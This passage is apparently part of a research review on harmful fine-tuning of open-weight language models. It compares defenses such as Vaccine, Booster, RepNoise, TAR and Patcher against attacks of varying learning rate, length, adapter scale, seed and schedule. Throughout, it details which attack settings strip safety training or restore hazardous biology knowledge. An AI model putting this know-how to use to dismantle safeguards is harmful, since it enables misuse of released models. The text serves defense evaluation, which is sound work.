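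Antibody's sweep over epochs didn't go as far as its sweep over learning rates, so the two don't show that it resists long training better than high learning rates. Learning rate times steps is a crude measure of how far an attack can move the weights. The longest run trained for 100 epochs on 1,000 examples. At the default batch size of 16, that takes 6,250 steps, which at a learning rate of 1e-5 gives 0.0625. Antibody started to fail in the run at 1e-4, where the default 20 epochs take 1,250 steps and give 0.125. A run of 200 epochs at 1e-5 would also give 0.125, and Antibody might have started to fail there too.

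Antibody's method of weighting training examples may explain the failure. During fine-tuning, it weights each example by how likely the model is to produce the supplied answer compared with a refusal. A safe model is unlikely to produce harmful answers, so they get little weight. As the model drifts toward unsafe behavior, harmful answers become more likely and their weight grows, which causes more drift. A higher learning rate probably speeds up this loop.

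The comparison also favors Antibody because Antibody acts during fine-tuning and Booster doesn't. Booster followed by Lisa would have been a fairer comparison, but Nguyen and colleagues report results for that combination only at the default settings, not at higher learning rates. With those settings, on the mathematics task with Llama-2-7B, it had a harmful score of 1.29, almost the same as Antibody's 1.24, though the model learned less mathematics.

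Antidote, Antibody and Patcher all come from researchers who were testing their own defense against older ones, so they had a reason to tune theirs more carefully and to pick settings where the others struggle. The Booster results show how much this could matter. The model with Booster learned much less mathematics than the undefended model in the Patcher tests, but more in the Antibody tests (16.3% against 10.9%), which used a different model. Patcher's developers searched over Booster's settings but may still have ended up with a poor version of it.

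The evidence about undefended models doesn't have this problem, since nobody gains by making the attack look weak at 1e-5. The admissions that Antibody and Patcher also weaken at high learning rates are credible for a similar reason. Precise rankings of the defenses deserve less trust. For example, RepNoise held up at 8e-5 in its developers' tests but was no better than no defense at 1e-5 in the Antidote tests, which used a different starting model and many more epochs.

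### Does a high learning rate just break the model?

A high enough learning rate ruins any model, and an attacker has little use for one that produces gibberish. If the attacks above worked only by ruining the model, we could learn little about its defenses from them.

In the RepNoise tests, the undefended model stayed fluent at every learning rate up to 1e-4, well above the rate at which it became harmful. Rosati and colleagues also trained models on harmless writing tasks at 8e-5, the highest rate in their main attacks. On one task, writing descriptions of video games, overlap with reference texts rose from 0.19 to 0.83 for the undefended model and from 0.20 to 0.83 for the model with RepNoise, so an honest user might well choose that rate.

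When a model breaks, its harmful score tends to fall, because gibberish isn't harmful. The undefended model scored 0.00 at a learning rate of 5e-4. A tester who tested only that rate and didn't read the answers could conclude that the model was perfectly safe. RepNoise's scores of 0.00 at 4e-5 and 7e-5 call for the same caution, because the attacked model wasn't fluent at those rates either. At 5e-5 and 9e-5 it stayed fluent and still scored low, so broken output doesn't explain all of RepNoise's success.

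The Patcher results are less clear. Raising the learning rate from 1e-5 to 5e-5 at rank 32 cut the undefended model's accuracy on math problems from 16.0% to 9.0%, and Booster's from 8.0% to 2.4%. The successful attack on Booster might not count under a strict capability limit, which requires the model to keep most of its general ability. The attack on the model with Vaccine is harder to exclude, because that model still solved 22.1% of the problems while answering 78.7% of the harmful prompts.

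The judge's scoring is also somewhat reassuring, because gibberish shouldn't earn a 5, the score for fully carrying out a request. In a separate check on answers to the same three sets of prompts, a human reader agreed with between 74% and 81% of the judge's harmful verdicts. The attack success rates may therefore be somewhat off, but broken output is unlikely to account for most of them. A test of general ability after each LoRA attack would have resolved this, but the paper reports only the mathematics results.

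Models also don't all break at the same learning rate. Llama2-7B-chat stopped producing fluent text at 5e-4 in the RepNoise tests, while the undefended model in the Antidote tests solved 23.3% of the mathematics problems at 1e-3, as many as at any other rate in the sweep. Testers have to find the limit for their own setup by raising the rate until the undefended model stops being useful.

Huang and colleagues also argue that a provider can't just forbid large learning rates, because good results on the user's task require them. Their sweep supports this only up to a rate of 1e-5. The undefended model solved 14.0% of the math problems at 1e-6 and 23.1% at 1e-5, but higher rates added nothing. In that test, a provider could have capped the rate at 1e-5 without hurting ordinary customers. The cap wouldn't have stopped the attack, because at 1e-5 the undefended model's harmful score was already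 80.1, the highest in the sweep.

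## What happens when the attacker trains for longer?

A longer attack gives the attacker more updates without a higher learning rate. The extra training takes little time, since Booster's default attack took only about six minutes, and few realistic attackers could run 100 iterations but not 1,000. Zloczower and colleagues cite a rule from research on attacks that alter a model's inputs, that testers should plot attack success against the number of iterations and check that doubling the number doesn't help.

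Training for longer can mean making more passes over the same data, using more distinct examples, or using more harmful examples. These often increase together. If an attacker doubles the dataset and keeps the number of epochs and the harmful fraction fixed, the steps, distinct examples and harmful examples all double. Testers need to separate them because a defense can withstand one kind of increase but not another.

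### Three epochs of harmful data

The largest experiment on longer training comes from Zloczower and colleagues, who applied six alignment-stage defenses to four chat models with public weights: Zephyr-7B-β, Qwen3-8B and two Llama models from Meta (Llama-2-7B-chat and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct). Two of the defenses were Vaccine and Booster. The other four were:

- VAA, which finds the safety examples that a model forgets most easily and gives them more attention during alignment.
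- CTRAP, which simulates one harmful training step and trains the resulting model to output a fixed error token in ordinary dialogue. Harmful fine-tuning should then ruin the model.
- SDD, which trains the model to answer harmful requests with fluent but unrelated text. Training it toward harmful answers should then damage its ability to follow instructions.
- SAM-unlearning, which makes a model unlearn unwanted material in a way that should survive small changes to its weights. Its developers used it on hazardous biology knowledge, and Zloczower and colleagues adapted it to harmful answers.

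The researchers attacked each of the 24 defended models at peak learning rates of 1e-5, 3e-5 and 1e-4, for a total of 72 runs, and attacked the four undefended models in the same way. Every run trained a LoRA adapter on 9,000 harmful BeaverTails examples for three epochs, or 3,375 steps. They saved 21 checkpoints (copies of the model) during each run. The StrongREJECT judge scored each checkpoint's answers to 1,000 unseen harmful prompts. Each checkpoint also answered 600 multiple-choice questions from four standard tests of general ability.

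In all 72 defended runs, the model was more harmful at the end than at release. The StrongREJECT score rose by 0.372 on average, with increases ranging from 0.022 to 0.520. On Llama-3.1 at the highest learning rate, the defenses made almost no difference to harmfulness after three epochs. The six defended models ended between 0.515 and 0.527, and the undefended model ended at 0.528.

The count of 72 out of 72 is less informative than it sounds, because a defense could work very well and still let harmfulness rise slightly, for example by 0.022. VAA on Zephyr is among the 72, although its score never exceeded 0.069. The comparison with the undefended model is a better test, and the Llama-3.1 result at 1e-4 is the strongest evidence in the experiment.

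The attacks at 1e-5 also weren't especially long by the crude measure of learning rate times steps. The learning rate rises and then falls during each run, so 3,375 steps are equivalent to about 1,690 at the full rate. At 1e-5, the product is 0.017, slightly less than the 0.02 of Booster's default attack. These runs were harsher than Booster's mainly because all of their data was harmful and their adapter scale was 32/16 = 2, 16 times Booster's.

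### How to read the curves

Zloczower and colleagues plot harmfulness and general ability as two curves for each run. The horizontal axis shows, on a logarithmic scale, how many tokens of harmful answers the model has trained on so far, including repeats. Models split text into tokens differently, so the same position on the axis represents slightly different amounts of training for different models.

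Each defended model's curve has to be compared with the undefended model's curve. The vertical gap between them shows how much less harmful the defended model is after the same amount of training, and the horizontal gap shows how much more training the attacker needs to make it equally harmful. If an undefended model reaches a score of 0.3 after 200 steps and a defended one reaches it after 400, the defense has doubled the training needed to reach that score, even if both models end at 0.5.

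Zloczower and colleagues conclude that most current defenses delay harmful fine-tuning rather than prevent it, though even "delay" may overstate the effect. In most defended runs, harmfulness rose within the first epoch, over the same range of training as in the undefended model, so the delay can't have been very long. The checkpoints are too sparse to measure it precisely. Fifteen of the 21 fall in the first 337 steps, while the learning rate is still rising, and only three fall in the rest of the first epoch, at steps 488, 718 and 1,057.

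Because of the slow start, the curves also can't show the minimum amount of training an attack needs. By step 104, a model has received the equivalent of about 16 steps at the full learning rate.

The learning rate falls toward zero near the end of the run. The first epoch takes a third of the steps but accounts for about 54% of the training when measured by learning rate. If a curve levels off in the third epoch, the low learning rate may be the reason, so the plateau is weak evidence that the defense would have held against further training at a higher rate.

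### When the attack also damages the model

An attacker wants a model that is both harmful and useful, so the ability curve matters as much as the harmfulness curve. At a learning rate of 1e-4, results varied a lot across defenses and models.

For Llama-2 defended with Vaccine, both harmfulness and the ability score rose, from 0.013 to 0.393 and from 0.451 to 0.537 respectively. One possible explanation is that Vaccine had reduced the model's ability somewhat and further training restored it.

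With CTRAP on Zephyr, harmfulness rose from 0.028 to 0.521 and ability fell from 0.574 to 0.501. CTRAP is meant to cause some loss of ability, but the model kept 87% of its score, so it did not collapse. The undefended Zephyr started with an ability score of 0.664, so the model with CTRAP was already 0.090 lower before the attack, and the attack reduced its score by a further 0.073.

*CTRAP* (2025), which introduced the defense, reports more favorable results. When a protected model was trained on purely harmful data, a loss the paper uses to track collapse rose sharply. The loss rose more gradually with a mixture of harmful and harmless data, and stayed low with harmless data alone. These curves suggest that harmful training sets off the trap, but a rising loss doesn't measure how much the model can still do, and the Zephyr model could still do most of what it could before.

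VAA on Qwen3 came much closer to ruining the model. Harmfulness peaked at 0.363 and ended at 0.241, while ability fell from 0.455 to 0.255, which is about what guessing would give, since most of the questions have four options. Ability also fell at the two lower learning rates.

This is odd, because VAA isn't designed to make a model collapse. *Vulnerability-Aware Alignment* (2025) fine-tunes an aligned model on ordinary instructions with 10% harmful data and counts how often the model's answer to each safety example changes from safe to harmful. It treats any example that changes at least once as vulnerable and aims to protect those examples better. The attack on Qwen3 used only harmful data, so it was far harsher than the one VAA uses to find vulnerable examples, but that alone doesn't explain why the model lost its general ability.

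The attacker doesn't have to keep the final model either. An attacker who saved checkpoints during the run on Qwen3 could use the one with the best combination of harmfulness and ability. A tester should therefore judge a defense by the checkpoint most useful to the attacker, which may come well before the last.

The ability scores are rough because, with 600 questions, chance could move each one by about four points in either direction. The 20-point drop for VAA on Qwen3 is much too large to be due to chance, but the 9-point rise for Vaccine and the 7-point drop for CTRAP are less certain. For four of the defenses, including Vaccine and VAA, Zloczower and colleagues also used these questions to help choose which version of the defense to attack. This probably made those models look slightly more able at release than new questions would have, so it may exaggerate some of the later losses.

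Each attack used a single random seed, and the three learning rates are different attacks rather than repeats of one. The differences of about 0.01 between defenses on Llama-3.1 are therefore too small to rank them on. The overall pattern doesn't depend on any one run, but all the runs used the same harmful examples from BeaverTails, which also supplied the test prompts, so a peculiarity of that dataset could affect every result. Different harmful data might erode the defenses faster or more slowly.

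### More passes over the same data

The number of distinct examples a model had seen also grew during these runs, even though the dataset stayed the same size. Each step used eight new harmful examples until the first epoch ended at step 1,125, and every later step repeated old ones. Harmfulness usually rose within the first epoch, while the model was still seeing new examples. Only three checkpoints come after the first epoch, so the experiment provides little evidence about the effect of repetition alone.

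In *Panacea*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) better isolated the effect of repeating data. They fine-tuned Llama2-7B on 1,000 examples, a tenth of them harmful, for 20 epochs in batches of ten. The first epoch took 100 steps, and the remaining 1,900 steps reused the same examples. The learning rate was 2e-5, twice Booster's default.

They tracked one model defended with Vaccine, one defended with RepNoise and one with no defense. The models started with different errors on harmful answers, but with more training steps, each model's error fell and its harmful score rose. Vaccine and RepNoise slowed the rise but did not stop it. This result is useful partly because the 72 runs included no defense of RepNoise's type.

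Slowing the rise still left the defended models with lower harmful scores after the usual 2,000 steps. In the main results on school mathematics problems, with a harmful fraction of 10%, the score was 25.4 with Vaccine, 32.0 with RepNoise and 45.8 without a defense. Vaccine's advantage may come partly from slower learning in general, since its model solved 13.5% of the mathematics problems and the undefended model solved 16.2%. The runs ended at 2,000 steps, so they don't show whether longer training would have closed the gaps.

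Wang and colleagues found that the undefended model's harmful score rose little early in fine-tuning, even though its error on harmful answers was already falling. In the last few hundred steps, the error leveled off and the harmful score rose sharply. This is probably because the error can shrink gradually, while the model switches from refusing to giving a harmful answer only once that answer becomes more likely than a refusal. If the test had ended a few hundred steps earlier, ordinary safety training would have looked much more durable than it was.

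Because of these results, Wang and colleagues defend the model after fine-tuning instead. During the user's fine-tuning, their method, also called Panacea, computes the change to the weights that would most increase the model's error on harmful answers, then adds that change at the end. A fine-tuning service could do this, but an attacker with the weights would skip it, just as they would skip Lisa.

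Some defenses cope better with repetition. Antibody kept its harmful score below 10% through 100 epochs at a low learning rate. Patcher also did well in the tests in *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks*, which used full-parameter attacks on a dataset of fixed size. As the number of steps grew, the gap between Patcher and the other defenses stayed about the same. Averaged over the different numbers of steps, attack success was 51.4%, 40.5% and 44.1% lower with Patcher than with no defense on three sets of harmful prompts. (These are relative reductions, so a fall from 50% to 25% would count as 50%.)

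The simulated attacks in Patcher's training were only 300 steps long, while the default test attack ran for 2,000, so its protection carried over to attacks several times longer than those used in training. But harmfulness may still have risen despite the steady gap, and the averages don't show how much protection was left at the longest setting.

Training for more epochs can add little harm because the model is already harmful after the first. In the Antidote tests at a learning rate of 1e-4, the undefended model was nearly as harmful after one epoch as after 40. A flat harmfulness curve over epochs therefore suggests that a defense works only if the curve starts low and the same attack succeeds on an undefended model.

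### More distinct examples

Patcher's protection was strongest when the attacker had a small dataset and weakened gradually as the dataset grew. Averaged over the sizes tested, attack success on one set of prompts was still 42.9% lower than with no defense.

*Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* hypothesizes that updates computed from a small dataset tend to push the weights along similar paths, which Patcher's simulated attacks cover fairly well. A large dataset produces noisier and more varied updates, some of which move the weights in directions the simulations missed. If this is right, a tester who only trained for more epochs on a small dataset would overlook Patcher's main weakness.

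However, the dataset comparison may not isolate the effect of the number of distinct examples. If the harmful fraction stayed at its default of 20%, the larger datasets also contained more distinct harmful examples, and those alone might have caused the damage, without the additional mathematics problems. The earlier evidence about Vaccine is even harder to interpret, because its advantage in the Lisa tests disappeared when the dataset grew from 1,000 examples to 5,000 and the number of steps also grew fivefold.

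A better experiment would fix the number of steps, the batch size and the harmful fraction, and vary only the number of distinct examples. Any difference in harmfulness would then come from the variety of the data. None of these three studies reports that comparison for Vaccine or Booster.

### More harmful examples

The effect of harmful examples is easier to isolate because a tester can replace harmless examples with harmful ones without changing the number of steps. Wang and colleagues did this with 1,000 examples and 2,000 steps. The table gives the harmful scores on the mathematics task.

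| Harmful fraction | Undefended | Vaccine | RepNoise | Booster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.2 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 4.6 |
| 5% | 27.5 | 15.6 | 22.2 | 21.0 |
| 10% | 45.8 | 25.4 | 32.0 | 42.3 |
| 15% | 56.2 | 40.3 | 42.9 | 60.7 |
| 20% | 67.0 | 55.2 | 54.0 | 69.3 |

In these results, an attacker needed roughly 50 more harmful examples in a dataset of 1,000 to reach a similar score against Vaccine as against the undefended model, and about the same number more against RepNoise. Vaccine scored 25.4 at a harmful fraction of 10%, close to the undefended model's 27.5 at 5%, and 55.2 at 20%, close to the undefended model's 56.2 at 15%. At a harmful fraction of 50%, Vaccine scored 76.0 and RepNoise 73.4, both higher than the undefended model at 20%.

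Booster helped at 5% and slightly at 10%, but at 15% and 20% it did worse than no defense. All of these runs had the same number of steps, so a test that increased only the number of steps at the default fraction wouldn't have revealed the reversal.

Patcher's developers also varied the fraction of the fine-tuning data that was harmful. Averaged over the fractions they tested, attack success was between 44% and 59% lower with Patcher than with no defense, depending on the prompts. As the fraction went from zero to 20%, attack success rose more gradually with Patcher than with the other defenses. These results are encouraging for a fine-tuning service that can filter out some of the harmful data, but someone who has downloaded the weights can use an entirely harmful dataset, as in the 72 runs.

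## Do tests that use only LoRA adapters flatter the defenses?

All 72 of those runs trained LoRA adapters, and so did the default attacks on Vaccine, Lisa and Booster. Someone who has downloaded a model can train all of its weights instead. If full-parameter attacks are much stronger, tests that use only LoRA make defenses look better than they are.

### Full-parameter attacks on three models

Patcher's developers designed it to withstand full-parameter attacks. In *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks*, they ran the default attack on all the weights of Qwen2.5-1.5B, using five random seeds. This attack trains for 2,000 steps at a learning rate of 1e-5 on data that is 20% harmful. They also attacked two larger models. The table gives the attack success rate, in percent, on 250 prompts from AdvBench, a public set of harmful requests. The undefended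 model had only ordinary safety training.

| | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen3-4B | Llama3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 56.0 | 56.2 | 90.7 |
| Vaccine | 72.6 | 70.9 | 92.8 |
| Booster | 57.4 | 52.0 | 88.4 |
| TAR | 91.2 | 92.4 | 80.8 |
| Patcher | 18.2 | 33.1 | 56.4 |

Booster made little or no difference on any of the three models, and Vaccine made the two smaller ones worse. Patcher helped on all three, though Llama3-8B still carried out more than half of the harmful requests.

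The TAR results are probably unfair to TAR. Patcher's developers cut its outer loop to 250 steps to keep its training cost close to that of the other defenses. Each outer step simulates attacks of 64 steps before updating the defended model, so TAR made far fewer updates than Vaccine and Booster, which trained for 15,000 steps. The starting model also had no safety training, and 250 updates may not have been enough to provide any. On Llama3-8B, the developers ran out of memory and used the checkpoint that TAR's developers had released. That checkpoint did better than the undefended model on AdvBench but worse on prompts from BeaverTails, at 64.8% against 48.3%. It also had a different training history from the other Llama3-8B models in the comparison.

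In the same paper's LoRA attacks, Vaccine also did worse than no defense, and Booster had a small advantage at best, so the results don't show that the two defenses failed because the attack trained all the weights. The models or the versions of the defenses may be part of the problem.

### How large is Patcher's lead?

The Patcher paper tests its own method, but it also reports enough extra results to check it. Averaged over three sets of harmful prompts, the default attack succeeded 51.1% of the time without a defense and 20.9% with Patcher, an advantage of 30 points for Patcher. The paper also varied the attack's harmless data, batch size, learning rate, optimizer and learning-rate schedule, one at a time. Patcher's advantage was smaller in all 11 variations, between 3 and 16 points. Even adding a warm-up at the start of the run, a mild change, lowered attack success on the undefended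 model to 38.9% and cut Patcher's advantage to 15 points. When the attack used other training objectives, the results ranged from a 7-point advantage to a 7-point disadvantage.

The choice of judge mattered even more. When four other judge models graded answers after the default attack, Patcher led by only 3 to 6 points. Its own scores fell slightly, to between 10% and 17%, but the undefended model's dropped to between 14% and 22%. Patcher still came first under every judge, but a lead of 4 points is a much weaker result than a lead of 30. Booster was 11 to 17 points worse than no defense under these judges, and Vaccine was worse still. So the evidence that Vaccine and Booster failed is stronger than the evidence that Patcher worked well.

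Patcher also did best when the attack resembled the simulated attacks used to train it, which drew on other harmful examples from BeaverTails. After an attack with BeaverTails data, the attack success rate on AdvBench was 18.2%. With harmful data from two other collections, the rates were 37.1% and 71.4%, compared with 70.4% and 76.1% for the undefended model.

### The same learning rate gives unequal attacks

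The full-parameter attacks on Qwen2.5-1.5B at different learning rates can be compared with LoRA. The table gives attack success in percent, averaged over the three prompt sets.

| Learning rate | Undefended | Vaccine | Booster | TAR | Patcher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1e-5 | 51.1 | 64.3 | 54.9 | 88.1 | 20.9 |
| 2e-5 | 57.3 | 64.9 | 58.3 | 89.4 | 44.7 |
| 5e-5 | 79.9 | 68.3 | 82.4 | 90.4 | 64.4 |
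| 1e-4 | 70.2 | 77.3 | 69.7 | 80.4 | 59.1 |

At a learning rate of 1e-5, full-parameter training succeeded 51.1% of the time against the undefended model, compared with 1.3% for LoRA at rank 32. At 5e-5, the gap was much smaller, with success rates of 79.9% for full-parameter training, 67.5% for LoRA at rank 32 and 73.9% for LoRA at rank 128. Most of LoRA's apparent weakness at 1e-5 therefore came from the learning rate.

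Booster also did about equally badly against full-parameter and LoRA attacks once they were strong enough to make the undefended model very harmful. At 5e-5, it was 2.5 points worse than no defense under full-parameter training, and its LoRA results were only slightly better.

The mathematics results also suggest that LoRA at a learning rate of 1e-5 undertrained the model. After the default attack, the model with Patcher solved 29.6% of the problems when all its weights were trained, but only 16.6% with a rank-32 adapter. Patcher's developers instead propose that a model trained to resist changes to its weights may have trouble learning through a low-rank update. They may be partly right, because accuracy with the adapter rose only to 19.1% at 5e-5.

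### What happens when both kinds of attack are tuned?

A fairer comparison gives each kind of attack the settings that suit it. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) searched for the most damaging settings for each attack on each of 21 models, and counted an attack only if the model kept at least 90% of its score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning. The average StrongREJECT score was 0.82 for full-parameter attacks and 0.81 for LoRA attacks.

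Both searches covered learning rates from 1e-6 to 1e-3 and runs of up to 1,024 steps. The LoRA attacks adapted both the attention and feed-forward layers and set alpha to twice the rank. Under these conditions, training a small adapter did almost as much damage as training the whole model.

This doesn't prove that the two kinds of attack are equal at every budget. The scale ends at 1, and most models scored close enough to it that a difference in speed might not show. If one kind of attack needed 100 steps and the other needed 500, they could both finish at about 0.8. Only five of the 21 models had an added defense, so the averages mostly describe models without one.

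The limit on lost ability matters here too. When Hossain and colleagues removed the limit and chose the settings with the highest harmfulness, full-parameter training cut Qwen3-8B's score on the general test from 59% to 18%. A full-parameter attack can change a model more freely than a LoRA attack can, and some of those changes damage the model's general abilities.

Their tests of Booster are better evidence about defended models because they compare a weak LoRA attack with a strong one. The weak attack could run for at most 64 steps with 2% harmful data. The researchers tuned Booster's settings against it, then searched again for the best attack under the same limits. On Qwen3-8B, Booster lowered the score from 0.56 to 0.07, and on the base version of Llama-3-8B from 0.56 to 0.41. Against the full-strength LoRA attack, every version of Booster they tested scored at least 0.82. Both attacks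 trained adapters, so the use of LoRA can't by itself explain Booster's success against the weak one.

Attackers also have practical reasons to choose LoRA. It saves memory and needs only about two-thirds of the arithmetic per pass that full fine-tuning does. It works on large models too, with Hossain and colleagues' LoRA attacks reaching 0.86 on Qwen3-32B and 0.93 on Llama-3-70B-Instruct. A test with a well-tuned adapter therefore represents a realistic attack, even for a model whose weights are public.

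### LoRA usually needs a higher learning rate

A shared learning rate puts LoRA at a disadvantage because LoRA works best at a higher rate than full-parameter training. *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), a study of ordinary fine-tuning by the AI company Thinking Machines, reports that LoRA's best rate was about 10 times that of full-parameter training across 14 Llama and Qwen models. The factor may be closer to 15 for runs shorter than about 100 steps, though the evidence for that is anecdotal.

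*Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* later reported a larger gap between the best learning rates for LoRA and full-parameter training. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026) trained nine models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters on four business tasks. The best LoRA rate stayed at about 1e-3 across model sizes, while the best full-parameter rate was about 3e-5, roughly 33 times lower. When they tuned both methods, full-parameter training did at least as well in all 72 matched comparisons, but LoRA achieved a median of 98% of the full-parameter improvement.

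The tenfold ratio between LoRA and full-parameter learning rates doesn't suit every task. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) compares the two methods on classifying prompts as safe or unsafe, with preset learning rates of 2e-4 for LoRA and 2e-5 for full-parameter training. LoRA scored higher at half its preset rate (86.2) than at the full preset rate (83.6), while full-parameter training scored about the same at its preset rate and at half of it. A factor of ten was therefore probably too high for that task.

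*One Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) reports how LoRA accuracy varied with the learning rate on Llama-2-7B, the main model in the Vaccine, Lisa and Booster tests. Average accuracy peaked at 77.6% near a rate of 2e-4. It fell to 66.2% at 5e-5, which is still five times the default attack rate, and to 61.1% at 5e-4, so a higher rate isn't always better.

These studies measure how well models learn useful tasks, and the best learning rate for removing safety training could be different, since removing it may take less learning than acquiring a new skill. But they show that running LoRA and full-parameter attacks at the same rate isn't a neutral comparison. In O'Neill and colleagues' study, 1e-5 is within about a factor of three of the best rate for full-parameter training but 100 times below the best rate for LoRA.

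People outside safety research also often make the mistake of keeping their full-parameter learning rate when they switch to LoRA, according to Thinking Machines' *LoRA Primer*. *Learning Rate Matters* (2026) found that the reported gains from improved versions of LoRA often come from tests with fixed or narrowly tuned settings. Tests of fine-tuning defenses have the same weakness if they use a single inherited learning rate.

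### The adapter scale makes some attacks weaker still

A learning rate for LoRA means little without the adapter scale, α/r. At the start of training, the matrix B is all zeros and A contains small random numbers. In the first step, AdamW moves each number in B by about the learning rate, so the first change to a weight matrix is roughly

change ≈ (α/r) × learning rate × SA

where each entry of S is +1 or −1, depending on which direction reduces the training error. At a given rank, the early change to the weights grows in proportion to both the learning rate and the adapter scale.

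Booster's default attack uses a rank of 32 and an alpha of 4. The LoRA attacks in *TamperBench* set alpha to twice the rank, which would be 64 at the same rank:

- 4/32 = 0.125
- 64/32 = 2
- 2/0.125 = 16

At the same learning rate, Booster's adapter initially moves the weights 16 times less. Put another way, its default rate of 1e-5 has the same early effect as a rate of 6.25e-7 with the larger alpha, which is below the lowest rate that Hossain and colleagues searched. (These ratios are calculations from the published settings, not results that the papers report.)

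When the ranks differ, α times the learning rate is a better guide to early progress than α/r times the learning rate. Thinking Machines found that, for a fixed α, learning curves were almost identical at the start of training whatever the rank. A higher rank adds more terms to the product BA, but dividing by r turns their sum into an average. The 72 long runs also had 16 times Booster's adapter scale (α/r) but only 8 times its α, so at the same learning rate they probably started learning about 8 times as fast.

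By the same measure, training with O'Neill and colleagues' best setting, a learning rate of 1e-3 with an alpha of 32, starts 800 times as fast as Booster's default attack. Booster's attack still does damage because it makes 20 passes over its data. It also speeds up, since changes to A have more effect once B is no longer close to zero.

For that reason, a small alpha isn't exactly equivalent to a low learning rate over a whole run. For a layer with 4,096 inputs, the numbers in A usually start between about −0.016 and 0.016. Over 2,000 steps at a learning rate of 1e-5, each could move by as much as 0.02, which is enough to change A substantially. At 6.25e-7, each could move by only about 0.001. The factor of 16 therefore applies to the early part of an attack and may overstate the difference by the end.

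Experiments on ordinary training support the general point. *Learning Rate Scaling across LoRA Ranks and Transfer to Full Finetuning* (2026) found that adapters with a smaller scale needed a substantially higher learning rate to get the best results. Booster's attack combines a small scale with a low rate. O'Neill and colleagues already used a good learning rate, and halving or doubling alpha made very little difference in their runs. So alpha matters most when the rate is far too low, as it probably is in the default attacks.

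### Does the low rank itself protect the model?

Harmful fine-tuning doesn't need much capacity. If it did, higher learning rates wouldn't fully make up for a low rank. Thinking Machines cites an estimate that neural networks can store about two bits per parameter, and estimates that a typical training set contains around one bit of information per token. A rank-1 adapter, the smallest possible, has 3 million parameters for Llama-3.1-8B, so it could store about 6 million bits. If 9,000 harmful answers averaged 200 tokens each, they would contain about 1.8 million bits. By this rough estimate, even a rank-1 adapter could memorize the entire dataset used in the 72 runs.

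The choice of layers probably matters more. Thinking Machines found that adapters on the attention layers alone learned worse than adapters on the feed-forward layers, even with about the same number of trainable parameters (0.25 billion on attention and 0.24 billion on feed-forward). Huang and colleagues adapted only the attention modules in the Vaccine tests, which may have made that attack weaker than one would expect from its rank and learning rate.

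Training an adapter at too low a learning rate can also make an effective defense look useless. Patcher showed no clear benefit under LoRA at a learning rate of 1e-5, because the attack did little damage even to the undefended model.

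## What happens when the attacker can try many settings?

Someone who has downloaded a model can attack it many times with different settings and keep the most harmful result, so a defense has to survive every attempt. If a tester runs each attack only once, a defense can look strong because that one attempt happened to fail.

In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested two defenses, RepNoise and TAR, by attacking the protected models that their developers had released. They mostly kept to the kinds of attack that the defenses were claimed to withstand in the original papers. Small changes to those attacks overturned the main results for both defenses.

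The TAR re-tests measure knowledge rather than refusals. Tamirisa and colleagues built one version of TAR to preserve refusals and another to remove knowledge that could help someone make weapons. Qi and colleagues tested the second version because the original paper reported only marginal gains for refusals. They measured accuracy on WMDP-Bio, a set of 1,273 multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology. Llama-3-8B-Instruct answers about 71% of them correctly. TAR lowers this to about 25%, the same as guessing. An attack succeeds if it raises accuracy again.

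### The same attack with another random seed

The original RepNoise code presented the training examples in a fixed order and always chose the most likely next token when generating answers, so repeating an attack gave the same result. Qi and colleagues turned on random shuffling, kept everything else the same and ran each attack five times. At learning rates of 6e-5 and 8e-5, the most damaging of the five runs made the model with RepNoise almost as harmful as the undefended one. The low scores Rosati and colleagues reported fell within the range of the five runs, so they were genuine, but an attacker could do much better by repeating the attack with a new shuffle.

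The re-tests of TAR used three full-parameter attacks, each with 1,000 steps at a learning rate of 2e-5. In the original paper, two of these attacks left accuracy at chance level and the third raised it to about 45%. In the re-tests, the best of five seeds for each attack reached more than 60%. With 1,273 questions, chance could move a score by about three points either way, so lucky guessing can't explain the recovery.

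Seeds also matter for models without a special defense, though apparently less. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports five fine-tuning runs that differed only in their seed. The widest range was for a Llama model with one billion parameters, whose harmfulness score varied from 0.73 to 0.82. Scores after attacks on RepNoise varied far more, from roughly the low scores in the original paper to nearly the undefended model's level. A defense that sometimes works and sometimes fails completely will produce this kind of spread, which an average over seeds would hide.

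### Other small changes

Qi and colleagues also replaced the developers' training code with a standard trainer from Hugging Face, a machine-learning company, and the model with RepNoise then became as harmful as the undefended model. The original code had trained the model to predict the prompts and the padding that fills out short examples, as well as the harmful answers, which probably weakened the attack. The new code trained only on the answers. It also sampled each token of the test answers instead of always taking the most likely one, so the trainer may not account for the whole difference.

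About 75% of the RepNoise test examples also appeared in the data that Rosati and colleagues had used to build and attack the defense. When Qi and colleagues repeated the attack with fully separate data, RepNoise again had no clear advantage over the undefended model.

The change of schedule is more surprising. One of the original attacks on TAR raised the learning rate over 30 steps and then held it constant. Qi and colleagues instead raised it over 100 steps and then lowered it along a cosine curve. The new attack recovered most of the lost accuracy consistently, where the old one sometimes failed. Yet it was smaller by the crude measure of learning rate times steps:

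- Original schedule: 30 × 0.5 + 970 = 985 steps' worth of training at the full rate
- New schedule: 100 × 0.5 + 900 × 0.5 = 500 steps' worth

The reason seems to be that fine-tuning a TAR-protected model produces extremely large gradients in the first few steps. Qi and colleagues suspect that these cause large, unintended changes to the weights, which damage the model and spoil the attack. A slower start avoids this problem, so a tester who only raised the learning rate or the number of steps could miss TAR's weakness.

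Tamirisa and colleagues had already found another weakness in TAR themselves. TAR partly withstood a full-parameter attack, but a LoRA attack with the same learning rate, number of steps and batch size largely defeated it. Qi and colleagues replicated this result.

One re-test needed no training. The first released version of TAR scored near chance when the questions came as plain text, but above 45% when Qi and colleagues put the same questions into Llama-3's chat format and read the full answers. A second version no longer had this problem, after TAR's developers removed biology examples that had slipped into the data for preserving the model's other abilities. But that version often answered basic biology questions with nonsense, and it solved only 4.8% of school mathematics problems, compared with 74.4% for the original model. It was also more willing than the original to answer harmful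 requests in general.

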